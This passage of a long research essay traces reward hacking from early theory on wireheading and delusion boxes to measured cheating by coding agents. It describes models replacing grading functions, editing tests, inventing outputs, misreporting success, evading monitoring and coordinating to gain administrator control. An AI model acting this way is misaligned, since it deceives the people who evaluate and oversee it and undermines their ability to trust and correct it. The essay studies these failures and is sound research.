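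To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, even though that function may change. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It passes the user, accepts the new function and collects diamonds. The result rests on two assumptions, that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second fails if, for example, other people can inspect the function before deciding whether to cooperate with the agent. The agent might then change its function to win their trust.

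To address the delusion box, the paper builds on Hibbard's idea by calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent must again plan as though the way it forms beliefs will stay the same, or it may resist improvements to that process. Its observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Above all, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by arriving at beliefs that the function misinterprets, which is reward hacking again, with the agent's beliefs as the flawed measure.

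## What did the 2016 research agendas predict?

The formal papers described perfect planners that nobody can build. In the summer of 2016, two groups of researchers restated the worry about reward for systems that engineers could train. Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June. A month later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight research problems for MIRI in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Both groups expected reward hacking to get worse as AI improved. Amodei and colleagues stressed that complicated systems would contain more flaws, while Taylor and colleagues stressed that more capable learners would be better at finding them.

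### Six causes of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues first imagine an agent whose reward is computed by a program with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. An agent that finds the bug can use it to get an extremely high reward. Nothing in the agent's training marks this as cheating, so it is as good a strategy as any other.

Amodei and colleagues argued that a few general causes keep producing bad objectives, and they named six. On this view, such cases are more than unrelated mistakes by careless designers that could be fixed by choosing each objective more carefully.

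Designers often want an agent to change something in the outside world that it can check only through imperfect sensors, which makes the goal partially observed. In theory, some reward based only on the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal. But that reward often depends on complicated events over a long period and is too unwieldy to use, so designers settle for something like the amount of mess the robot sees, which the robot can reduce by closing its eyes.

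Complicated systems also have more bugs. For example, an agent could in principle use bugs in a Super Mario game to run arbitrary code. Suppose each part of a system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an exploitable flaw. A system with 100 parts then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a system with 1,000 parts has about a 63% chance. These are the chances that a flaw exists, not that the agent finds it.

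Some rewards refer to abstract concepts, such as whether a piece of work achieved its purpose. Designers may need a neural network to recognise these concepts, and such networks can badly misjudge inputs constructed to fool them, called adversarial examples. If a learned reward depends on thousands of variables, an agent may be able to exploit it when its value is absurdly high along just one of them. This is close to Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument, applied to the neural networks of 2016.

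The example for Goodhart's law is the robot that pours bleach down the drain. Feedback loops are a special case, in which the measure amplifies itself. Suppose an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which make the type larger still. An advert that was briefly popular by chance can then dominate permanently, and clicks no longer reliably show which adverts are useful. This can happen without a clever agent looking for loopholes.

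The last cause is that some physical device has to compute the reward. A program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score, if it could act broadly enough in the world. Amodei and colleagues call this failure environmental embedding. They were most worried about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also thought this form of reward hacking would be particularly hard to avoid.

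Few of these dangers were new. GenProg had already deleted the files its grader relied on, and Eurisko's rule H59 had falsified its own credit record. The argument that the cases share causes is more useful, because it implies that new cases will keep appearing after designers have fixed the old ones.

Amodei and colleagues made their testable predictions in a few sentences around the list. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and thought it might become more severe with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer periods. They conceded that in the fairly simple systems of the day, the problems might not occur, or engineers could correct them without much harm. For example, a company could replace a broken advertising system after losing some revenue. They also wrote that an agent that has found an easy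 way to get a high reward "won't be inclined to stop". This is nearly true by definition for an algorithm that reinforces whatever scores best, so it doesn't tell us much.

### Ten remedies

Amodei and colleagues also suggested ten remedies, which they called preliminary. Several would make the grader harder to fool. Careful engineering, including mathematical proofs that parts of the program are correct, could prevent the buffer overflow. Designers could train the learned parts of the grader to resist adversarial examples, though this helps only against hacks of that kind. They could also combine several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest, but a single trick may fool all of them. A more ambitious idea was to make the grader an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and people rate poorly. This works only if the grader is in some sense more powerful than the system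 it grades.

Other remedies aimed to stop the agent from tampering with its reward. Designers could train the reward function in advance and freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. But a frozen reward function's errors go uncorrected, and chatbots later learned to produce plenty of text that their reward models overrated. Adversarial blinding would stop the agent from learning how its reward is determined. "Variable indifference" would produce an agent that maximises reward without trying to alter the reward function or the people around it, but this describes the goal more than a method for reaching it.

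A proposal called model lookahead would base an agent's reward on the states it plans to reach. Designers can't use reward to punish an agent after it has replaced its reward function, but they can punish it for planning to do so. Yudkowsky's AI also judges the change before making it, but here the designers judge it, which requires them to be able to read the agent's plans.

Capping the reward removes the incentive to try unlikely strategies with enormous rewards, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because the robot can get the ordinary maximum reward that way.

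The remaining idea was to detect hacking instead of preventing it. Designers would leave a plausible weakness in place as a trip wire, watch it, and stop any agent that exploited it. This would also let researchers measure how often agents cheat when they can. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious. An untouched trip wire would then not show that the agent was safe, just as good behaviour does not show that Bostrom's patient AI is safe.

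### Why a better learner might do worse

Taylor and colleagues consider a learner that plays a video game for points. If it finds glitches that give very high scores, it will exploit them and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about. A more capable learner is better at finding glitches, so improving the learner can make it less likely to win the game as the programmers intended.

Suppose honest play can earn at most 1,000 points and a well-hidden glitch earns 10,000. A weak learner plays honestly and gets 600, and a better one gets 900. A still better one finds the glitch, gets 10,000 and stops playing properly. Scores rise with ability throughout, but performance at the real game first improves and then collapses. This prediction is more specific than the usual complaint about flawed measures, because it includes when the collapse should come: once learners are capable enough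 to find the glitch. It depends on the glitch being harder to find than a decent honest strategy, since otherwise weak learners will exploit it too.

A second prediction is that a learner has an incentive to conceal defects in its objective if it wants to keep that objective and can represent what its programmers believe and want. Programmers who discover a defect will try to repair it. Taylor and colleagues credit this scenario to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It requires the learner to care about its objective beyond the moment of repair, which they assume without argument.

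They also tried to solve the delusion box problem, using the example of an AI whose job is to make sure someone gets lunch. The designers train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person would pass all three checks. Adding sensors helps only until the AI can fool those too.

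Their proposal was to let the AI summarise each state of the world, *S*, as a short list of numbers, φ(*S*), and to compare it with a state *G* in which there was certainly a sandwich:

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²

The utility *U* is highest when the two summaries match. The AI would choose φ so that the summary helps predict what it will observe after any later action. A printed photograph of a sandwich then gets a low utility, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But a delusion box can show a convincing sandwich whatever the AI does. The AI would observe the same things with the box as with a real sandwich, so the two summaries may be identical.

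Taylor and colleagues suggested that making φ change only slowly might solve this problem. Just before the AI enters the delusion box, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so its summary is far from φ(*G*). If no single step can move the summary far, the AI's first state inside the box must also be far from φ(*G*). They said the idea needed more work, and it seems that a summary that moves a little at each step could still reach φ(*G*) over a long stay in the box.

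They remark that an AI has no obvious reason to build a virtual world when it could just make a sandwich, but that it is more likely to build one if the task is very difficult. Ring and Orseau's formula for the goal seeker supports this, because the agent needs less confidence in the box when the real task takes more steps. Researchers can test this by giving one agent the same opportunity to fake its results on easy and hard tasks.

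Asking people to judge the results has limits too. A system that writes novels could copy an existing one with slight rewording. A human reader may miss the plagiarism even if they are much more intelligent than the system, because some kinds of cheating are easier to do than to detect. Taylor and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Paul Christiano, who also worked on *Concrete Problems*, that the system should submit a report with its work, such as a list of the books it drew on. Designers would then have to reward an informative report even when it reveals something that lowers the novel's score.

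Some of MIRI's other problems assume that the AI knows its goal but pursues it too literally or too hard. An AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers might make extremely tiny ones, because they take fewer resources to make and still count. An AI told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it has to make sure that it really made them and that its sensors were working. Bostrom had suggested asking only for a good enough result, but he acknowledged that this could fail too. If the AI needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it thinks of might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

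### Similar problems, different machines

Amodei and colleagues wrote mostly about learning systems like those that already existed, but more complex and autonomous. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that can make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems well beyond the state of the art, and they drew problems from the same book, including concealment, strange edge cases and excessive optimisation. But MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, explained that the agenda was meant to help most if advanced AI arrived relatively soon and descended fairly directly from the methods of the time, which is roughly what has happened.

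Both agendas drew on the formal papers, including those of Hibbard, Everitt and Hutter, and Ring and Orseau. Amodei and colleagues wanted to turn the delusion box into an experiment. They proposed worlds in which it would arise naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation where an agent could alter the light around itself. Taylor and colleagues treated the delusion box as a problem to solve before anyone built a system clever enough to make one.

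The agendas also differed in their standards for a remedy. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the AI not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Adversarial blinding and trip wires both fail this test. The standard is reasonable for a superintelligence, but applied to the systems of 2016, it would have ruled out methods that people could try immediately and whose failures might have been informative.

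### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known example of reward hacking appeared in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

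Their agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It turned in a large circle and kept knocking them over, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20% higher than human players' scores, and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

An ordinary learning algorithm exploited a flaw that experts had overlooked, which fits the general expectation about flawed measures but is much weaker evidence for anything more specific. The game counted the points correctly, so the agent didn't tamper with its reward. The agent was given no information that the game was a race, so we can't say that it disregarded a goal it had understood. The example doesn't compare weak learners with strong ones, or simple games with complicated ones, and OpenAI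 didn't report how many other games in the benchmark went as intended. The example is also hardly a successful forecast, because *Concrete Problems* had already mentioned agents that used glitches to win video games, and Dario Amodei was an author of both that paper and OpenAI's report.

The flaw also looks easy to fix. Judging by the average scores, a finishing bonus of a little more than a fifth of a typical human score would have made racing score higher than circling. That supports the view that reward hacking is a series of separate mistakes by designers. OpenAI preferred more general remedies, such as learning from human players, who would nearly all try to finish the race. Another idea was to infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but OpenAI warned that this could also go wrong. An agent that learned from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty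 might apply that lesson in a setting where the consequences are serious.

### Buckets, whisky and learned rewards

Leike, Martic and colleagues ran the experiment with delusion boxes a year later, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built a set of worlds on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. In the worlds that test for a flawed goal, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

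In one of these worlds, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent walks into a particular square, it puts a bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. This is a small delusion box, and the algorithms learned to use it by trial and error, so an agent can delude itself without the perfect planning that Ring and Orseau assumed. The agent in this world also had no way to know that the bucket was a trick. As Leike and colleagues point out, it couldn't tell the bucket square from one that turned on a sprinkler.

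A grid version of the boat race gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth over an arrow instead of completing laps. This earned the same reward as racing, so the agent had no reason to race, whereas in CoastRunners circling earned more than racing.

In another world, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is absent. Both algorithms took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues note the similarity to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the point at which a patient AI stops pretending to be cooperative. The similarity is fairly superficial, because the agent had experienced both conditions throughout training and had learned whether the shortcut was penalized in each.

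The whisky world tests whether an agent will avoid a harmful change to itself, as older writings claimed it would. An agent on its way to gold worth 50 points can stop to drink whisky worth 5, after which it acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a different learning rule walked around it. The standard rule estimates what the agent could earn if it acted perfectly afterwards, whereas the other estimates what it would earn given how it will actually behave. Yudkowsky and Omohundro described agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves, but whether a trained agent does so may depend on technical choices such as the learning rule.

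Leike and colleagues said that failures on the hidden score were to be expected, since neither algorithm had a way to handle a faulty reward. They also argued that ordinary progress should make agents better at coping with unfamiliar surroundings, because doing so earns more reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it.

If hand-written rewards are the problem, designers can use a reward model instead, as they later did for chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed extending this method to complex real-world tasks, with the user still giving feedback while the agent trains. They hoped that an accurate enough model would eliminate misspecified goals as a class of problem, but they did not promise success.

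The scheme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. The plagiarised novel is a counterexample to the second assumption. For tasks too complex for people to judge, the plan was to train agents to help the user evaluate the next agent. That may help, but the user then has to trust the agents that assist with the evaluation.

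Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the gridworlds, began collecting real examples in a public list, which had 30 entries in April 2018. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at around 60. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. In another, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding it. The examples of tampering with the reward channel in *Specification gaming* were hypothetical, such as a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

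Like the collection of stories from simulated evolution, the list can't show how often reward hacking happens. It is better evidence that the boat was not an isolated mistake. Designers had missed dozens of loopholes, each of which looks obvious in hindsight.

### How specific were the predictions?

Four claims from the two agendas do best against the five questions for a specific prediction.

| Claim | System and condition | What an observer would see | Date or level of capability | Who might have denied it |
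|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: hacking becomes more common | Learning agents, as they and their environments become more complex | More high scores with the task undone | None given | People who blamed individual designers |
| Taylor and colleagues: a better learner can do worse | A learner trained on a score with a loophole | Rising scores and falling performance at the real task | Able to find the loophole | People who expected smarter machines to behave more sensibly |
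| Taylor and colleagues: harder tasks make self-delusion likelier | An agent that can fake its own observations | More faking on hard tasks than on easy ones | Able to build a convincing fake | Few people |
| Taylor and colleagues: learners have an incentive to hide defects | A learner that knows its programmers would repair its objective | The learner keeps the flaw from them | Able to represent their beliefs and wishes | People who expected machines to defer to their programmers |

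The claim about complexity is the least precise, because "more common" could mean several things. The number of reported cases will rise as more people use AI, even if each system cheats less often. A fairer measure is how often an agent hacks its reward when it has the opportunity. Better graders could also offset the effect of complexity, so that rate might fall even if the argument about bugs was correct.

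Researchers disagreed about MIRI's claim that better learners are more likely to exploit a flawed reward. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that higher performance could make surprising behaviour more likely, but could also make an agent better at avoiding unsafe states. Krakovna and colleagues sided with MIRI, arguing that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. An experimenter could settle this for a particular task by training weaker and stronger learners on the same flawed reward. The general question is harder because "capability" covers both skill at finding loopholes and understanding of what people want. A game-playing program improves only in the first, while a language model improves in both, and the two may have opposite effects on whether it exploits the reward.

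The claim about difficulty is easy to test, but confirming it wouldn't teach us much about AI in particular. People also cheat more when they can't meet a target honestly, and anyone who had read Campbell would probably have expected the same from machines.

Concealment is the most distinctive of the four and the easiest to misread. A model that exploits a flaw in its tests and leaves this out of its report may be protecting its objective from repair, as Taylor and colleagues predicted. Or it may have learned to leave out cheating because graders marked down earlier attempts that admitted to it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by keeping the task and grading the same and varying only what the model believes will happen if someone finds the flaw. A model protecting its objective should hide the flaw more often when it expects the discovery to lead to retraining.

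## Do today's models game their graders in the ways foreseen?

Coding agents have made the predictions of 2016 much easier to test. These language models write and run programs, often on the same computer as the tests that grade them, so they have many chances to cheat. Measured rates of cheating range from well under 1% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count as cheating.

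### Impossibly fast programs

METR, an organisation that tests what new AI models can do, saw more and more impossibly high scores in the first half of 2025. In one task described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader had already computed the correct answer to check the program's output against. o3's program found that stored answer and returned it, and also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the running time. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

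METR found hacks in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. In RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the grader mattered. METR warned that its checks may have missed many cases.

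People who tried METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. These people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

It is often hard to tell a hack from a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The prompt tells the agent to put the instructions first, so an agent that passes the tests has broken them. Some tasks have a single wrong answer like this, and others have two tests that require different results from the same input.

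GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-wrong-answer tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and 54% of the contradictory ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-wrong-answer tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems. Anthropic's Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. For example, GPT-5 defined an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but not tricks like this. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks.

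Commercial products behave similarly. *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of coding tests, found explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Sales quotas and missing articles

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, a customer-service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the test measures how much more often it leaves out the link when the customer is hostile. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, including one that recommends replacing the assistant.

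In their data-entry task, the model has to summarize an article, but the file that should contain it is empty. The grader checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file was empty, read the grading program and then invented a summary.

All the leading models tested gamed their tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The settings make cheating easy so that weaker models can do it too, which means the results may miss more complicated hacks by stronger models.

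### Rates from a developer's own training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports how often the model cheated during training. One automated check looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward through such cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

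Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the check flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. The very low rate of rewarded cheating therefore reflects how well the environments resist cheating at least as much as it reflects the model. Anthropic also cautions that whether such an attempt is wrong often depends on the context.

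Training models to use ordinary computer programs, with windows and a mouse, went worse. Some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the model could earn reward by guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models in new environments that had not had this fault in training. Every model tried to get past the login screen in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. On other new computer tasks, it hacked about 15% of the time. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded or allowed hacking, and Anthropic removed them from later training until it could improve them.

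Rates like these depend on what a developer thinks to look for. In a separate 2026 report on incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### The six causes from 2016

Most of these cases fit the causes of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed. One fits the least familiar cause, a feedback loop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train new ones, which made the mentions even more frequent.

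| Cause named in 2016 | Recent example | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Inventing a summary because the grader checks only the format | In several models, but rarely once the prompt lets them skip an impossible task |
| Complicated systems | Getting past login screens in computer-use training | Often: around half of Anthropic's computer-use environments had openings or rewarded hacking |
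| Abstract rewards | A reward model for personality that favours goblins | Known cases, but no reliable rate |
| Goodhart's law | Writing code to satisfy a wrong test | Often: up to 92% of tasks for GPT-5 under a loose prompt |
| Feedback loops | Training new models on the goblin answers | Few reported cases |
| Environmental embedding | Editing the tests or replacing the marking function | Often, where the agent can reach the grader's files |

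Amodei and colleagues worried most about an agent that coerces the person who gives the reward, and none of these studies tested for that. The closest case is the customer-service agent that withholds a rating link, which is far from coercion. Most of the measured hacking targets programs rather than people, partly because programs are easier to study.

Evidence from today's models supports the 2016 argument that new hacks would keep appearing after designers fixed the old ones. For example, Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to reach it.

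### Do better models cheat more?

Taylor and colleagues predicted that a more capable learner would find loopholes that a weaker one missed. This happened in Anthropic's computer-use training. The company had checked the environments for hacks before using them, but partly with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks Mythos 5.1 later found.

Whether more capable models cheat more often is less clear. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheated more often on one set of software tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the known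 fix. But looking up the fix is cheating only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can work it out. A user with a broken program might be delighted if an agent found an existing fix.

There is also good evidence that more capable models sometimes hack less. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5% respectively. Rogero also cites SpecBench, a test of long coding projects, in which more capable models hacked less overall.

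Developers have been training their models not to cheat while also making them more capable, so a simple comparison of old and new models mixes the two effects. Differences between companies suggest that this training matters a lot. It seems likely that greater capability makes more hacks possible, and that a developer's other choices largely determine how many the model uses.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is more direct. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its tasks more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the first model's. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings but by only 43% in the others, which makes sense if the training consisted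 largely of coding and mathematics.

Part of the increase may come from ability, because some models made too little progress on the data-entry task before reinforcement learning to be able to cheat. The researchers also couldn't see the training, so they don't know whether it rewarded hacks or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models they compared hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

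Taylor and colleagues also thought that self-deception would be more likely on harder tasks. Results on cheating in general seem to conflict. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of *easy* tasks. In their experiment, honest success is impossible at every difficulty, and an agent must understand a complicated program well enough to cheat on it. Their result therefore shows that cheating is harder on hard tasks, but doesn't test whether a model cheats more when honest work is unlikely to succeed.

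### Did the model know?

Unlike the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information that it was supposed to race, o3 has a great deal of information about what programmers want. METR showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 had produced and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its hack was what the user wanted.

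METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on the task where it had cheated every time. For this test, METR ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

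With 20 runs per prompt, 80% and 95% are 16 and 19 runs, so the differences mean very little. But unclear instructions can't easily explain why a model plans to cheat in most runs after a request not to.

In other tests, the wording of the prompt greatly changed how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. o3's rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so an agent that chose the tests had arguably obeyed half of its instructions. The strict prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues let the model end the task by asking for a human,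 the rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These results suggest that models hack for at least three reasons. One is that they are sometimes confused about the task. In one of METR's tasks, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly believed came with the task. METR counted this as hacking but wasn't sure it was cheating, since there were no answers to steal. Claude Opus 4.1 justified another apparent hack as a way to keep a program compatible with older versions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

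A model can also hack out of habit. METR notes that o3 receives no reward for its score in METR's tests, so its behaviour there probably reflects what earned reward in training. The password guessing by Anthropic's models also looks like a habit, because training had rewarded it and the models then did it in every run in new environments.

The third possibility is that a model recognises the hack as unwanted and chooses it anyway. o3's ten answers are good evidence that it could recognise the conflict, but METR asked only after o3 had made the plan, so o3 may not have considered the conflict while planning. The written reasoning that models produce before they act is better evidence. Rogero reproduces passages in which OpenAI models, during training, considered how to get round a test and wrote "Let's hack". He also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included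 an explicit rationale. But many of those rationales presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem, so a model can reason about a hack without admitting that it is wrong.

A board-game experiment shows deliberate choice more clearly. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played a large version of tic-tac-toe against a program that they had almost no chance of beating honestly without help. A win added 10 points and a loss subtracted 1. The models could give up points for a hint, or cheat by tampering with the game. As researchers increased the deduction for a hint, all three models took fewer hints and cheated more. A fixed habit would not change with the deduction in this way. Smaller models often took a hint even when the deduction was so large that winning was no better than losing.

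The same researchers looked for the action that came before a hack. They restarted four of o3's games from just before and just after each action, 20 times each, and compared the outcomes. The largest change came when o3 tried to read the code of its opponent or of the hint program. The attempt failed and gave it no useful information, yet o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. GPT-5 showed no such effect. Four games are suggestive at best, but an early attempt to snoop may make o3 more likely to cheat later, in which case both choice and habit can affect the same model's behaviour.

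As Bostrom said, a system can know what its users want and still act against it, so the sceptics who thought understanding would be enough to prevent this were wrong. There is less support for the stronger claim that such a system *will* exploit its score whenever it can. Bostrom's AI cares about its users' wishes only as a means to its own goal, whereas GPT-5 usually stopped cheating when it had an acceptable way to give up. This suggests that GPT-5 isn't completely indifferent to its users' wishes, but the evidence is weak because training may have taught it to treat asking for help as a successful result.

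Taylor and colleagues expected that a learner that understood its programmers would have a reason to hide its hacks. But in 2025, METR found that models described their hacks quite openly, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect a flawed objective from repair. Later figures are mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 clearly misreported its own work in 0.18% of training episodes in environments it shared with earlier models, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6. But Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks. We can't infer the motive from either figure. METR warned that punishing every hack a monitor catches could teach models to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

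### How cheating spreads

The early texts explain why a system would exploit a particular flaw, but they do not predict that learning to cheat on coding tests would change how the system behaves in unrelated situations.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported what happened when a model learned to game its graders. According to an online summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they first taught the model about hacks, such as ending a program early with a signal that falsely reports success. They then trained it in real coding environments that had been used for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and were vulnerable to those hacks. Once the model hacked successfully more than about 2% of the time, its scores for bad behaviour rose on all their tests at once. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage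 safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The researchers had given the model knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But the hacking probably caused some of the other misbehaviour, because preventing it also prevented much of the rest. In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well where there was no obvious grader.

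One remedy from the 2025 research, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, is especially hard to explain in the old framework. The model may keep hacking, but the behaviour spreads much less to other situations. In the theories of Ring and Orseau or of Amodei and colleagues, a hack that earns a given reward is the same hack whether or not anyone permits it. But permission seems to change what a language model learns from the hack. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while one with permission learns only a trick for passing tests. This explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

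Agents can also cooperate to find and use exploits. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal company software system for over two months, first to pass messages and coordinate, and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when this caused a crash in early July 2026. It fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Rogero thinks that training the models while these hacks were succeeding reinforced their habit of looking for exploits together. The early writers mostly imagined a single machine facing its designers, but measuring how often one agent cheats when working alone may miss what several agents can do together.

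## Do trained models seek reward itself?

Reward hacking shows that a model gets reward in unintended ways, but it doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. Most of the early arguments about wireheading apply to trained models only if training on reward also makes reward their goal.

### Does reward become the goal?

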